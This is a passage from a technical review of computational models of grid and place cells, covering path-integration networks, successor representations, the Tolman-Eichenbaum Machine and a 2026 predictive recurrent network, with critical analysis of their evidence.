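The exponential is close to 1 when two positions have nearly the same code, and falls towards 0 once their codes differ by much more than σ. The factor χ(x, x′) = 1 − exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2l²) is small for positions closer than l, so similar codes for nearby positions incur little penalty. The function p gives more weight to positions that the animal visits often. The researchers also required each neuron's activity to be non-negative and fixed its average squared activity.

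Requiring neurons' activity to be non-negative favours regular lattices. The wave cos θ falls to −1, so a neuron whose activity follows it needs an added constant of 1 to avoid going negative. That constant uses some of the neuron's limited activity without distinguishing any positions. Adding a quarter of cos 2θ, a wave of twice the frequency, raises the lowest point to −0.75, so the constant can be smaller. Adding waves at further multiples of the base frequency helps in the same way. In two dimensions, this gives a single neuron a lattice of firing fields.

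One such neuron uses many of the frequencies available to the population. Other neurons can reuse the same frequencies if their maps are shifted copies of the first neuron's map, because a shift changes only the mix of sine and cosine in each wave. A limited supply of frequencies therefore leads to a module, a group of neurons whose maps share one spacing and orientation but have many different shifts.

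The shape of the lattice depends on which waves are useful. Waves much shorter than l separate positions that the code does not need to tell apart. Waves much longer than the area the animal visits barely change within it. The useful frequencies lie in a ring between these limits, and a hexagonal lattice fits more of its frequencies into the ring than any other lattice. Centre-surround targets favoured a similar ring, but here the precision the animal needs and the area it covers set the limits.

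Several modules appear because of the exponential. Once two codes differ by more than σ, separating them further gains almost nothing, so the population does better to separate positions whose codes are still similar. New waves help most with this if their periods have no simple ratio to the existing ones, which is why periods 4 and 6 wasted cells in the corridor example. But each neuron needs waves with periods in simple ratios to keep its activity above zero. Modules meet both needs by having simple ratios within each module and none between modules. When Dorrell and colleagues used an error that keeps falling as codes move further apart, they got only one module.

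The matrix rule is fully proved. The rest of the argument is partly heuristic, but numerical searches support it, producing three modules of roughly hexagonal units. The theory also predicts that neighbouring modules should differ in orientation by about 3 to 8 degrees, which agrees with a preliminary look at Stensola and colleagues' recordings. The theory predicts that the best code in three dimensions is a regular lattice, but grid cells recorded in animals moving through three-dimensional space have irregular fields. Dorrell and colleagues take this as a sign that animals navigate suboptimally in three dimensions, though the theory could equally be flawed.

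In this work, the researchers adjusted the waves directly, using a formula that contains the true position x. No network learned to track position, so the work explains which code is best but not how an agent could acquire it.

### Codes that preserve distance

Another demand on the code is that steps of equal length should change it by equal amounts, whatever their direction or starting point. Mathematicians call this property conformal isometry. Gao, Xie and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Grid Cells as Vector Representation of Self-Position Coupled with Matrix Representation*, combined it with the matrix rule. They scaled every code to length 1 and required that, for short steps,

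g(x) · g(x + d) = 1 − α‖d‖².

The left side measures how similar the two codes are, and α sets how quickly the similarity falls with distance. A larger α gives a finer lattice.

The model formed square lattices with four or five units and hexagonal ones with six or more. The limit on frequencies explains the difference. Four or five units can hold two waves, and six can hold three if there is no constant. With two waves at right angles, all directions are equivalent only for very short steps, while with three waves 60 degrees apart, they are equivalent over longer steps too. Gao and colleagues did not ban negative activity, so hexagonal lattices can form without that ban.

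Gao and colleagues' model needed position data, because it stored a separate code for each square of a 40 × 40 map and looked the codes up by true position. They also built in the modules by dividing the units into blocks that could not affect one another. Of the 96 units, 76 counted as grid cells, but the threshold was a grid score of only zero.

Given a starting position and 400 movements, the model's estimate of its position was off by about 1.2 squares on average. It could also plan a route by repeatedly choosing the movement whose matrix made the current code most similar to the goal's, and it reached the goal in more than 99% of 1,000 trials. For these tests, however, the researchers trained the model without the distance-preserving demand and required only that the similarity between codes fall smoothly with distance across the whole map. The tests are therefore better evidence that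 the matrix rule works for navigation than that hexagonal patterns help with it.

Later models of this kind were recurrent networks with place cells attached. *Conformal Isometry of Lie Group Representation in Recurrent Network of Grid Cells* (2022) reports hexagonal patterns and accurate path integration, but leaves open whether the hexagons came from the recurrent network or from its interaction with the place cells. Pettersen and colleagues partly answered that question in *Self-Supervised Grid Cells Without Path Integration*. They trained one network, without place cells or movement to track, to preserve short distances under a limit on its capacity. It still developed strongly grid-like units.

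Dorrell and Whittington explain this result by another ring of useful frequencies. Waves much longer than the relevant distances hardly change over those distances, and very short waves make the representations of neighbouring positions too different. If the network has to preserve distances across the whole environment, the ring disappears and place cells become the best code.

### Training on shuffled journeys

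Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete had criticized the Stanford group's position targets, and they later worked with colleagues to train a network without any. *Self-Supervised Learning of Representations for Space Generates Multi-Modular Grid Cells* (2023) describes this recurrent network, which had 128 units and received only velocities as input.

Each round of training used 60 random steps of up to 15 cm along each axis, shuffled into 130 different orders to make 130 journeys. The order of the steps doesn't change where they lead, so all the journeys ended at the same point, and many crossed on the way. The network began each journey in the same internal state.

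At each step, a small additional network turned the velocity v into a matrix W(v). The recurrent network multiplied its current activity by this matrix, set negative values to zero, and scaled the result to length 1. The update therefore depended on the movement and the current activity, as in the matrix rule, but was no longer strictly linear.

The training error had four parts:

1. The separation loss applied to pairs of moments, on the same or different journeys, at which the agent was more than 5 cm apart. For codes g and g′, it added exp(−‖g − g′‖² / 2σ²), the same exponential that Dorrell and colleagues used, with σ = 0.4.
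2. The path invariance loss applied to pairs less than 5 cm apart and added ‖g − g′‖². It was zero only if every path to a place produced the same code.
3. The capacity loss was minus the squared length of the average code. It pulled all the codes together, against the separation loss, so that the places in the training data took up as little of the available range as possible and left room for others.
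4. The conformal isometry loss was the variance of ‖gₜ − gₜ₋₁‖ / ‖vₜ‖ over short steps. It was zero if the code changed by the same amount per centimetre in every direction.

In the main example, the trained network had three modules, each with its own spacing. Several modules also appeared when the researchers varied the main settings by a factor of about three, but they lacked the computing power to test a wider range.

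| Part removed | Result |
|---|---|
| Separation loss | No clear spatial firing patterns |
| Path invariance loss | No clear spatial firing patterns |
| Shuffling of the steps | No clear spatial firing patterns |
| Capacity loss | One module |
| Conformal isometry loss | Several modules, with lattices closer to square |

Lowering σ produced units that resembled place cells. With a lower σ, codes can be closer together and still count as different, so 128 units can distinguish more places without having to combine repeating patterns.

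Schaeffer and colleagues examined a module closely in the network trained without the capacity loss, where most units belonged to a single module. These units had almost identical spacings and orientations, their shifts covered the full range, and their joint activity formed a torus. This matches a real module well, but the detailed evidence doesn't come from the network with three modules.

The spacings did not come from the width of a place-cell target, which is an advance on the Stanford networks, but it isn't clear what did determine them. Schaeffer and colleagues list the number of modules, the ratios between spacings and the choice between square and hexagonal lattices as open questions. Their work therefore doesn't explain the ratio of about 1.4 found in rats.

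The network also worked outside the area it had trained in. Training journeys stayed within 1.2 m of the start, but the lattices kept their spacing in boxes 2, 3 and 4 m wide, on smoother paths that avoided the walls. The rate maps would have blurred if the network's internal representation of position had drifted badly. By contrast, DeepMind's network usually stopped updating its position estimate beyond the wall of its training arena. Schaeffer and colleagues' network had no arena to memorize, because the matrix for a given velocity was the same everywhere and no target tied a code to a particular spot. The network had no position output, so this test gives no error in centimetres to compare with the earlier networks.

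### How much position information the training uses

Schaeffer and colleagues state that their method needs "no information about absolute spatial position, only relative spatial separation". That is accurate, but relative separation is itself a lot of information. Computing the separation and path invariance losses requires determining whether two points on different journeys were within 5 cm of each other. The program does this by adding up the steps of each journey, so it solves the path integration problem exactly and uses the answers to train a network to solve it.

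All the journeys start from the same point, so these sums amount to coordinates. The network never receives them, and they affect its training only through a judgement of whether each pair of positions is near or far. One judgement contains little information, but 130 journeys of 60 steps give about 30 million pairs in each round. Together, the judgements largely determine the layout of the places visited, except for its rotation and whether it is mirrored.

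Shuffling the steps supplies some of this information without adding them up, because two journeys made of the same steps end at the same place on a flat floor, whatever the order. But the losses also compare points along the way, where shuffling is not enough because the two journeys may have used different steps by then. The other two losses need less information, since conformal isometry uses only the length of each step and capacity uses no spatial information.

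The method is still self-supervised in the usual sense, because the program can calculate every near-or-far judgement from the velocities that the network receives. A wheeled robot could do the same from its own motion sensors, without external tracking, though sensor errors would make some of the judgements wrong. The method is less convincing as an account of how a young animal learns, because the animal would already need an accurate path integrator to train its own. An animal might instead recognize a place by sight or smell when it returns, but this network receives no such input.

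The label "self-supervised" can also be applied to networks trained on position targets. In *Shared Spatial Memory Through Predictive Coding*, a team of agents searches a maze for a hidden goal while exchanging short messages. Each agent tracks its movements with a recurrent network, and the paper says that grid-like units form there "without any explicit spatial supervision". But its methods section describes a network that learns to output the activity of 256 simulated place cells and 32 head-direction cells, all calculated from the agent's true position and heading. DeepMind used the same kind of targets in 2018. The true position and heading also set the network's starting state.

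The evidence for hexagons is also weaker than it looks. The model's grid score averages the correlations at each set of angles, while the common form uses the least favourable correlation in each set. The model's score is therefore never lower than the common one and is usually higher. Training typically continued until scores settled above 0.3.

The agents navigate well. When the message limit dropped from 128 bits per step to 4, their success rate fell from 73.5% to 64.4%, while the rate for agents that broadcast everything fell from 67.6% to 28.6%. Disabling the movement-tracking network fragmented and distorted the agents' maps, which shows that an estimate of position is useful for combining views. The test doesn't isolate the effect of the grid-like units, and these results don't show that an agent can learn such an estimate without labels.

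### Which code is best under which demands

To separate the effects of the different demands, Dorrell and Whittington searched for the best code under four combinations of them. Activity had to be non-negative, with a fixed overall strength. They either imposed the matrix rule or left it out. They used either a linear error, which suits a decoder that takes weighted sums, or a nonlinear one such as the exponential above, which suits a decoder that responds to combinations of neurons. When neurons were few, they found these best codes:

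| | Without path integration | With path integration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear decoding | Place cells with one field each | One module of grid cells |
| Nonlinear decoding | Place cells with several irregular fields | Several modules of grid cells |

Grid cells are a poor choice if the agent only has to know where it is, because all the cells in a module fail to distinguish the same places. Cells with irregular fields avoid this problem. The repeating firing pattern of grid cells is worthwhile only when the code must also track movement.

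When there were more neurons than places to distinguish, single-field place cells were the best code in all four cases. They separate every place, a weighted sum can decode them, and a matrix can pass the activity from one cell to the next. Grid cells are therefore a solution for an animal that has too few neurons to give each place its own. The Stanford network had 4,096 units in an arena 2.2 m wide. Divided into 5 cm squares, that arena has only 1,936 places, so the network's grids probably came more from its targets than from a shortage of neurons.

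The evidence for the bottom right of the table is limited. Dorrell and Whittington know of only two models in which several modules emerge as the best solution: their own earlier theory and the network trained on shuffled journeys. Both use the same exponential, so they are not independent. The second is also weaker support because, without the capacity loss, it formed only one module despite having a nonlinear error and a movement rule. Perhaps one module was enough for journeys that never went beyond 1.2 m, and the capacity loss pushed the network to form more. The *eLife* editors also found some gaps in the logic of Dorrell and Whittington's review.

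No model yet accounts for all four facts about grid cells. Models with a matrix for each movement can produce hexagonal lattices, shifted copies and several modules, but they have no conjunctive cells, because movement acts by changing the connections. Standard recurrent networks have fixed connections and receive velocity as an ordinary input, so they could in principle develop conjunctive cells, but they have used band-like units instead and rarely form more than one module. Dorrell and Whittington suggest that a circuit could implement the changing matrices if movement signals controlled which connections were active, and that this might give the model conjunctive cells.

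## Models that learn how places connect and what is seen in each

The networks in the previous section learned from sums of movements. An animal can also learn which places follow one another and what it sees in each. The resulting map has a layout, which is how the places connect, and contents, which are what the animal finds at each place. The layout is much the same in every open room, but the contents differ. An agent that stores the two separately could reuse the layout in a new room and would only have to learn the contents.

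### Expected future visits

The successor representation is a map of the layout alone. Peter Dayan introduced it in 1993, and Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman, in *Design Principles of the Hippocampal Cognitive Map*, proposed that the hippocampus computes it. For two places s and s′, it is the number of visits that an agent now at s can expect to make to s′, with later visits counting for less:

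M(s, s′) = E[Σₜ γᵗ 1(sₜ = s′) | s₀ = s].

Here 1(sₜ = s′) equals 1 if the agent is at s′ after t steps and 0 otherwise. The discount γ lies between 0 and 1, so a visit t steps from now counts as γᵗ of a visit. If the transition matrix T holds the probability of each single step, then Tᵗ holds the probabilities for t steps, and the sum becomes

M = I + γT + γ²T² + … = (I − γT)⁻¹.

Suppose six places, numbered 0 to 5, form a ring, and the agent steps to either neighbour with equal probability. With γ = 0.5, an agent at place 0 can expect these visits:

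| Place | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted visits | 1.16 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.31 |

The first number is above 1 because the agent is already at place 0 and may return.

The agent can use these numbers to find rewards. The value of a place s is the discounted reward the agent can expect from there. It equals the sum of M(s, s′)R(s′) over all places s′, where R(s′) is the reward at s′. If place 0 holds a reward of 1, the values of the six places are the numbers in the table, and an agent that always steps to the neighbour with the higher value takes a shortest route to the reward. If the reward moves to place 3, M stays the same and the agent only has to learn the new R.

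The agent doesn't need to know T in advance. After each step from s to s′, it moves row s of its estimate slightly towards the sum of one visit to s and γ times row s′. But it does need to know which place it is in. Stachenfeld and colleagues gave each place its own label, so no two places could look the same, and the agent had to learn only how the places connect.

### Why the eigenvectors look like grids

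A column of M gives the expected visits to one place from every starting point. Plotted over an open room, the column forms a peak that fades with distance, much like the firing field of a place cell. The peak stops at a barrier, because the agent cannot step through it. On a track that the agent usually runs in one direction, the peak stretches backwards, because an agent that starts before the place will probably visit it. Experimenters have found both effects in the place cells of animals.

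Stachenfeld and colleagues linked grid cells to the eigenvectors of M. An eigenvector of a matrix is a pattern that the matrix rescales without changing its shape. On the ring, one such pattern assigns the values 1, ½, −½, −1, −½ and ½ to places 0 to 5. Applying T replaces each value with the average of its two neighbours, which here is always half the original value. T therefore multiplies the whole pattern by λ = ½, and M multiplies it by

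1 + γλ + γ²λ² + … = 1/(1 − γλ) = 4/3.

The pattern is one period of a cosine around the ring. Another eigenvector is the same wave shifted by a quarter of a period, and the rest are waves with zero, two or three periods. Waves appear because every place on the ring has the same connections, so shifting a pattern and then applying T gives the same result as applying T and then shifting. *Prediction and Generalisation over Directed Actions by Grid Cells* (Yu, Behrens and Burgess, 2020) describes the two-dimensional case. On a floor that wraps around in both directions, the eigenvectors are plane waves, and sums of them can form a grid.

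In a room with walls, some eigenvectors resemble lattices. They break at barriers, and in a maze of parallel corridors they repeat in each corridor, as real grid cells do. According to the review *Predictive representations* (2024), they also distort in a trapezoidal room and tend to align with straight walls, like real grid cells. These similarities are evidence that grid cells are sensitive to the layout of a room.

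Dorrell and Whittington point out other ways in which the match is poor. Each module contains only two eigenvectors, like the two one-period waves on the ring, far too few for the range of shifts in a real module. Any mixture of the two waves is also an eigenvector, so a modeller could add more shifts, but the theory gives no reason to. Many eigenvectors are bands or shapeless blobs, particularly in rooms that aren't square. Lattices also appear only if the agent wanders at random, while real grid cells stay hexagonal when an animal moves in other ways. The theory also doesn't explain conjunctive cells.

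The basic version also can't integrate a path, because T averages over every direction the agent might take. Yu and colleagues showed that one set of waves works for all directions. A step east shifts each wave by a fixed fraction of its period, so the model needs only a new multiplier for each wave. With little noise, their model tracked position perfectly for up to 1,000 steps. Their method is close to the rule of one matrix per movement and has the same weakness. Both assume that a step has the same effect everywhere, so obstacles need a separate correction.

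### Moving the goal

An agent with a successor representation should adapt quickly if only the reward changes. Côté-Gauthier, Precup and Prémont-Schwarz (2026), in *Grid Cells as Spectral Successor Features*, tested this in a maze with 84 open cells. They calculated eigenvectors for a random walk over the 336 combinations of cell and action and used 128 of them as features. The expected future total of each feature is its present value times 1/(1 − γλ), as on the ring, so the agent only had to learn how strongly each feature predicts reward.

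The goal alternated between two cells every 250,000 steps. The eigenvector agents kept nearly the maximum return throughout, while two other networks lost most of their return each time the goal moved. But those networks had to learn from images of the maze, whereas one eigenvector agent received features from a million-step random walk that had covered the whole maze, and the other received its current cell as input. Côté-Gauthier and colleagues therefore describe the comparison as a bound on what the method can achieve rather than a fair contest.

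They also describe a case where the method fails. A mouse has to walk down a narrow corridor with lava on both sides to reach some cheese. The method calculates the value of each step as if the mouse will wander at random afterwards. A mouse wandering at random in the corridor would probably step into the lava, so the mouse never enters. The researchers removed the lava from their maze for this reason.

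The paper calls the eigenvectors grid cells, following Stachenfeld's theory, but the agent's success doesn't depend on a hexagonal pattern. These features measure distance along the available routes, so two places on opposite sides of a wall count as far apart. DeepMind's 2018 agent, by contrast, was supposed to use grid-like units to find the straight-line direction to a goal.

Two other models replace the place labels with signals that a brain might supply, though these inputs already encode space. de Cothi and Barry (2020), in *Neurobiological successor features for spatial navigation*, start from boundary vector cells, which fire when a wall is at a certain distance and compass direction. Yamazaki (2026) combines spatial signals from the medial entorhinal cortex with signals about context and motivation. The model's place cells cluster around objects and rewards, as real ones do.

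A successor representation also doesn't reflect a link the agent has never used. If someone opens a door between places 0 and 3 of the ring, M doesn't change until the agent walks through the door. In a new building, the agent has to start again with an empty M.

### A layout that carries over to new environments

In *Generalisation of structural knowledge in the hippocampal-entorhinal system* (2018), Whittington, Muller and colleagues built a model that keeps what it has learned about layout when it enters a new environment. They developed it further in *The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine* (2020). The name refers to Edward Tolman, who studied cognitive maps, and the neuroscientist Howard Eichenbaum, who studied memory.

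The model follows an agent that wanders over a grid of points. Each point has an object, drawn at random from a set of 45. The square grids in the 2018 version had between 64 and 144 points, so the same object often appeared in several places. At each step the model receives the current object and the direction of the next move, and has to predict the next object. It never receives a position. The directions are arbitrary symbols, so the model has to learn that a step left undoes a step right.

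Suppose the agent sees a banana, goes east to a tree, north to a book and west to a door. It then goes south from the door for the first time. A model that has learned the layout of a grid can work out that the agent is back at the start and predict the banana. A table of which object follows which could not be used to predict it, because the agent has never made this move.

The model does this with two kinds of code, one for position and one for the combination of a position and an object:

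1. When the agent moves, the position code g changes to f(g + Wₐg), where Wₐ is a matrix for the action a, and f cuts off values below −1 or above 1. The matrix for "north" is the same everywhere.
2. When the agent sees an object, the model multiplies the activity of position units by the activity of units that represent the object. Each product has its own unit, which is active only if both of its inputs are. These units are the model's version of place cells.
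3. The model strengthens the connections between product units that are active together, a rule known as Hebbian learning. A single visit is enough to store a memory of which object was where.
4. To predict the next object, the model updates the position code for the coming move and feeds it into the memory. The activity settles into the stored pattern that fits this position, and the model reads the object from it.
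5. When the real object appears, the model can use it as a cue to recall where it has seen that object before. This corrects errors in the position code, much as a robot using SLAM corrects its position when it recognizes a place.

The two parts learn at different speeds. The memory connections change at every step and start again from zero in each new environment. The matrices change slowly, through training on the prediction errors, and carry over between environments. Because the objects are shuffled for every environment, the only lasting knowledge that can help is knowledge of the layout.

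Successful prediction requires a position code that differs between places, so that their memories don't get mixed up, and stays the same on every return to a place. Here these requirements come from the need to predict objects. Schaeffer and colleagues later imposed much the same requirements through separation and path invariance losses, which relied on calculated positions.

### Predicting links the agent has never used

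Whittington and colleagues tested the 2018 model on moves the agent had never made before but that led to a point it had already visited. The model correctly predicted the object there far more often than the 2% expected by chance. It also remembered objects long after seeing them, although each round of training covered only 25 steps. Learning the layout typically took 200 to 300 environments, with 2,000 to 5,000 steps in each.

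The 2020 study compared the model with two ideal agents. One knows the layout, so it can infer every link after visiting each point once, while the other has to try every link. On a small hexagonal grid, the first agent needs only 18 steps to infer all 42 links. The trained model's accuracy rose with the share of points it had visited, not the share of links it had tried, as expected if it had learned the layout.

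The same method also worked for non-spatial relationships. The model was trained on many family trees, with relationships such as "parent" and "sibling" as the "actions". Given that Bob is Cat's brother and Cat is Fran's mother, it could then identify Fran as Bob's niece. This supports the idea that the hippocampus handles spatial and other relationships in the same way, although it doesn't show that the brain works like the model.

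These are strong tests of transfer, but the conditions were easy. The model always received the correct object and direction, with no noise. Each model was trained on only one kind of structure, so a model trained on grids was tested on grids of other sizes, not on mazes with new walls. The programmers also chose the agent's moves, so the model did not navigate. An agent would need another method for choosing a route to a goal.

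### What the units resembled

Many units in the position code fired in regular grids, and others fired in bands. The grids were square in the 2018 model, which the researchers attributed to the environment, where each point had four neighbours. For the 2020 study, they added environments where each point had six neighbours, as in a triangular lattice. Some units then developed hexagonal patterns, while others still had square ones.

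The hexagonal firing patterns are weaker evidence of a likeness to grid cells than they look, because this agent could move only along the axes of a hexagonal lattice, inside a hexagonal room, whereas a rat in a box can walk in any direction. A better likeness is that units that fired at nearby places in one environment also did so in the next, as real grid cells do, even when the environments differed in size.

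The designers built the modules into the model by dividing it into five parallel streams, each with its own position units and memory units. The streams meet only in the memory. The designers also gave the streams different numbers of units and arranged the memory so that broad-scale streams could influence fine-scale ones but not the reverse. The model learned the actual spacings, but its design already separated the units into five groups and encouraged those groups to take different scales. In a later review with Dorrell, Whittington describes the modular structure as "baked" into the network.

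Other cell types appeared when the researchers changed how the agent moved. When it spent more time near the edges, some position units fired along the borders. When it tended to approach certain objects, some units fired at a fixed distance and direction from any such object, like object-vector cells in the entorhinal cortex. To get the second result, the researchers also had to give the model a signal that marked these objects and hide the agent's actions from the part that makes predictions.

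Like place cells, the product units fired in one or a few places, and those places changed from one environment to the next. In Whittington and colleagues' model, the new locations are not random, because a product unit needs input from its position units as well as its object. Researchers had generally thought that the new locations of place cells were random. If the model is right, a place cell that fires where a certain grid cell is active in one room should tend to move to another spot where that grid cell is active in the next room.

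The researchers checked this in existing recordings from seven rats and four mice that had each explored two environments. For each pair of place and grid cells, they measured how strongly the grid cell fired at the place cell's peak, then correlated these values between the two environments. The correlation was 0.32 across 115 pairs in the rats and 0.27 across 64 pairs in the mice, both higher than expected by chance. The model gave 0.31. For a second measure, the distance from the place cell's peak to the nearest grid peak, the correlation was significant in the rats but only a trend in the mice.

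These correlations are better evidence for the model than its rate maps are, because the programmers did not design it to reproduce them. The correlations are modest, but a strong correlation would be surprising if place cells receive input from several grid modules. However, any theory in which grid cells help determine where place cells fire could predict something similar, so the result doesn't favor this model over those theories.

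In another task, mice run laps of a track and get a reward on every fourth lap. Some of their hippocampal cells fire at one spot but only on one of the four laps, and the model's product units did the same. Its position units also distinguished the laps, so the model predicted that cells in the entorhinal cortex, which nobody had recorded in this task, would too.

### DeepMind's Spatial Memory Pipeline

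A view of a room is much harder to recognize than an object with a fixed identity, because the view changes whenever the animal turns its head. *The Spatial Memory Pipeline* (2020), by Benigno Uria, Borja Ibarz and colleagues at DeepMind, addresses this problem. Its model received the agent's movements and images from the agent's viewpoint, but no positions or compass headings.

The model compresses each image into a short code and stores some of these codes in memory slots. A new image reactivates the slots whose codes resemble its own. Recurrent networks use self-motion to predict which slots these will be, and the training error is the mismatch between the predicted and reactivated slots.

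The training is therefore self-supervised. The model has less to predict than networks that generate the next image (covered in a later section), because it only has to pick out the stored views that will match. It still has to learn how turning and walking change the view. Two images taken from the same spot in opposite directions can have nothing in common, so the networks need to track heading as well as position.

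Some of the model's units behaved like head-direction cells, some like place cells and some like boundary vector cells. Others resembled egocentric boundary cells, which fire when a wall is at a certain distance and direction from the animal's body, such as just to its left. The model had thus turned the agent's first-person views into a description of the room that did not depend on which way the agent was facing. Uria and colleagues do not list grid cells among the types they found, so grid cells do not seem necessary for predicting views from self-motion.

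The team then used the network's activity as input to reinforcement-learning agents. The agents learned how to act from reward, using spatial codes that the network had learned by predicting images. In unfamiliar environments, they could reuse behaviour they had already learned, and they adapted faster than existing reinforcement-learning agents. The boundary and head-direction codes may explain this, because a unit that signals a wall just to the north does so in every room, unlike a stored view, which is useful only in the room it came from. Behaviour that depends on such a unit can therefore still work in a new room.

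## A network that learns grid and place cells by predicting its next observation

DeepMind's Spatial Memory Pipeline learned by predicting views, apparently without forming grid-like units. In *Unsupervised Emergence of Spatial Structure from Sensorimotor Prediction*, Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz (2018) had already trained a simpler network to predict what a sensor on a simulated arm would detect after the arm moved. When the surroundings shifted between trials, the network's code for the arm's joint angles came to reflect how the sensor's positions were arranged. That code was usually only three numbers, so we can learn little from it about grid cells.

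In May 2026, a group based at the University of Pennsylvania described a recurrent network that forms both grid-like and place-like units while learning only to predict its next observation. In the main run, 58 of the network's 2,048 units were grid-like and 307 were place-like. The group believes this is the first model to produce both types from a single objective without training either directly.

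### Why joining two existing models failed

The group had already modeled place cells in *Time Makes Space* (Wang, Di Tullio and colleagues, 2024), which trained a recurrent network to fill in missing sensory readings. As a simulated animal wandered around a room, the network received a noisy list of readings with some entries hidden and had to output the complete list. Many of its active units each came to fire in one part of the room.

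Geometry explains why a unit can behave like a place cell. The readings at each spot in the room define a point in a space with one dimension per reading. Neighbouring spots give similar readings, so the points form a smooth, curved surface. A unit that can't fire at a negative rate divides this space with a flat boundary and is active on only one side. If the boundary cuts off a bulge in the surface, the unit is active in one patch of the room, like a place cell. A unit whose activity kept rising from one wall to the other would be less useful, because it would dominate the reconstruction over much of the room.

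Simply connecting this model to a recurrent network of the kind that forms grid-like units failed. A likely reason is that the Stanford networks had relied on place-cell targets with one field each and an inhibitory surround. The gap-filling task does not give the model's place-like units a surround, and in large rooms some of them have several fields.

No existing model produced both grid and place cells, so Wang, Morris and colleagues (2025), in *REMI*, trained the grid units in a combined network on simulated grid-cell activity. The 2026 network learns without that simulated activity.

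### The network and its training

Half of the network's units receive input from outside. The other 1,024 receive signals only from other units. Every twentieth of a second, the network goes through the same cycle:

1. It receives an observation of 1,024 numbers. Each number has a 20% chance of being hidden, in which case the program substitutes that channel's average over the arena.
2. It receives the animal's speed and how far it has turned. These signals are body-centred, so they don't reveal which compass direction the animal is facing.
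3. Each unit combines its previous state with signals from the other units and, if it has any, its outside input. Random noise then disturbs the result, and more active units get more noise.
4. A weighted sum of the units with outside input gives a prediction of the next observation. The training error is the squared difference between this prediction and the complete next observation.

Without the noise, the update in step 3 is

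h(t + 1) = (1 − α) h(t) + α [W φ(h(t)) + B u(t)],

where h is the state of the units, u is the outside input, and W and B are the connections. The function φ(h) = log(1 + eʰ) keeps the signals between units positive, and α, normally 0.5, sets how quickly old activity fades.

The main biological constraint is that W follows Dale's law, the principle that a neuron either excites other neurons or inhibits them, but not both. In most artificial networks, a unit can do both. The group randomly made 80% of the units excitatory and 20% inhibitory at the start, and training could change the strength of their connections but not the sign.

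Place-like units formed among the units that received outside input, and grid-like units formed among those that did not. The proposed explanation is that the two types have different roles. A partly hidden observation lies off the surface of possible observations, and place-like units move it back to the nearest part of that surface. In this account, grid-like units track how the animal moves along the surface, which helps the network predict the next observation.

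### The role of inhibition

Without Dale's law, the number of grid-like units fell from 58 to 3. In another variant, with altered inhibitory feedback, no unit met the standard for a grid cell, although place-like units still formed. The grid-like units, unlike the place-like ones, therefore seem to depend on how inhibition is organized.

An earlier paper, *Learning place cells, grid cells and invariances with excitatory and inhibitory plasticity* (Weber and Sprekeler, 2018), shows how inhibition could have this effect. It simulates a single neuron whose excitatory and inhibitory inputs vary across the room. Whenever the neuron fired too much at some spot, a learning rule strengthened the inhibition there. If the inhibitory inputs varied more gradually than the excitatory ones, the added inhibition spread beyond the spot and surrounded it with a ring where the neuron couldn't fire. The next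 firing field formed outside the ring, and fields packed together this way on a floor form a hexagonal lattice. When the inhibition was the same everywhere, only one field remained, as in a place cell.

In the 2026 network, all inhibition comes from the 20% of units that are inhibitory. If these units receive input from many excitatory units, their activity should vary gradually across the room, which would create the same kind of surround. That would explain why Dale's law matters, but the drop to three grid-like units doesn't show that this is the mechanism.

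The drop from 58 grid-like units to 3 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the count varies widely between random seeds. Ten runs with different seeds produced 30.0 ± 19.2 grid-like units and 299.4 ± 4.9 place-like ones. The main run's 58 was therefore well above average, and 3 is only about 1.4 standard deviations below the average. The second variant formed no grid-like units, which makes an effect of inhibition more believable, but measuring the size of that effect would require several seeds per variant.

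The same caution applies to how the group divided the units. It tried four other splits of the 2,048:

| Units with outside input | Units without | Place-like | Grid-like |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1,536 | 263 | 68 |
| 768 | 1,280 | 302 | 43 |
| 1,024 (main run) | 1,024 | 307 | 58 |
| 1,280 | 768 | 307 | 94 |
| 1,536 | 512 | 313 | 12 |

The group suggests that the last network had too few units without outside input to form many grids. But its 12 grids are within one standard deviation of the average for the standard split, and the network with the next fewest of these units had the most grids. The table shows that both grid and place cells can form without an exactly equal split.

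### Masking, stability and movement

Masking contributes mainly to the place-like units, which form because the network learns to fill gaps. In *REMI*, more place-like units formed when the researchers hid more of the input. The 2026 group reports that noise and masking together set the balance between its network's two cell types.

Another constraint keeps the network stable over long training. After each update, the program nudges every unit's total outgoing connection strength back towards its starting value. When the group switched this off, both cell types still appeared within 50,000 updates, but the grid patterns later faded. Moving the network to a new room could also make the training error grow without limit.

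Grid-like units still formed when the network received compass directions instead of turns, and even when it received no movement signals. The network can infer movement by comparing successive observations. This makes it less dependent on an internal compass than most path-integration networks, but it also means that its grid-like units are not evidence that it adds up self-motion, which an animal in the dark has to do with far fewer observations to help it.

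### What the observations give away

The observations are synthetic. For each of the 1,024 channels, the program filled a map of the arena with random numbers and smoothed them so that the value changed gradually from place to place. It used four smoothing widths (6, 8, 10 and 12 cm), each for 256 channels. The animal's observation is the list of the 1,024 values at its current location, whichever way it faces.

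These observations contain a lot of information about position. With 20% masking, about 819 channels remain visible, and two distant places are very unlikely to match on all of them. The network therefore has almost no perceptual aliasing to overcome, unlike the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine.

The smoothing also determines how similar two observations are. Away from walls, random numbers smoothed by a Gaussian of width σ have an expected correlation of

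exp(−d² / 4σ²)

between places a distance d apart. Averaged over the four widths, this is about 0.70 at 10 cm and 0.09 at 30 cm. At the animal's average speed of 40 cm per second, it moves 2 cm between observations, and the correlation is about 0.985. A network that simply expected no change would already predict well, so much of the difficulty must come from the hidden entries and the noise.

The formula also gives the exact similarity between positions for an evenly spread set of Gaussian place cells of width σ. In the Stanford theory, only this similarity matters to a network that reads out its targets through weighted sums. Learning to predict these observations therefore teaches a network roughly as much about position as learning to output plain Gaussian place cells would. Although the training differs less from training on position targets than the change of name suggests, it is still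 self-supervised in a useful sense, because an animal has its own next observation but not a list of its place cells' correct activities.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that plain Gaussian targets produced no lattices in simple recurrent networks, so the 2026 network's hexagonal patterns can't come from a surround in the targets. The best candidate for their source is the network's own inhibition.

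It is less clear how well the result would hold with rougher observations. The 2024 model relied on the same smoothness, and *Time Makes Space* predicts that rapidly changing sensory input will disrupt place fields. In Weber and Sprekeler's model, the smoothness of the inhibitory inputs also set the grid spacing. If the same holds in the 2026 network, its grid spacing depends partly on smoothing widths that the programmers chose.

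### Counting grid-like units

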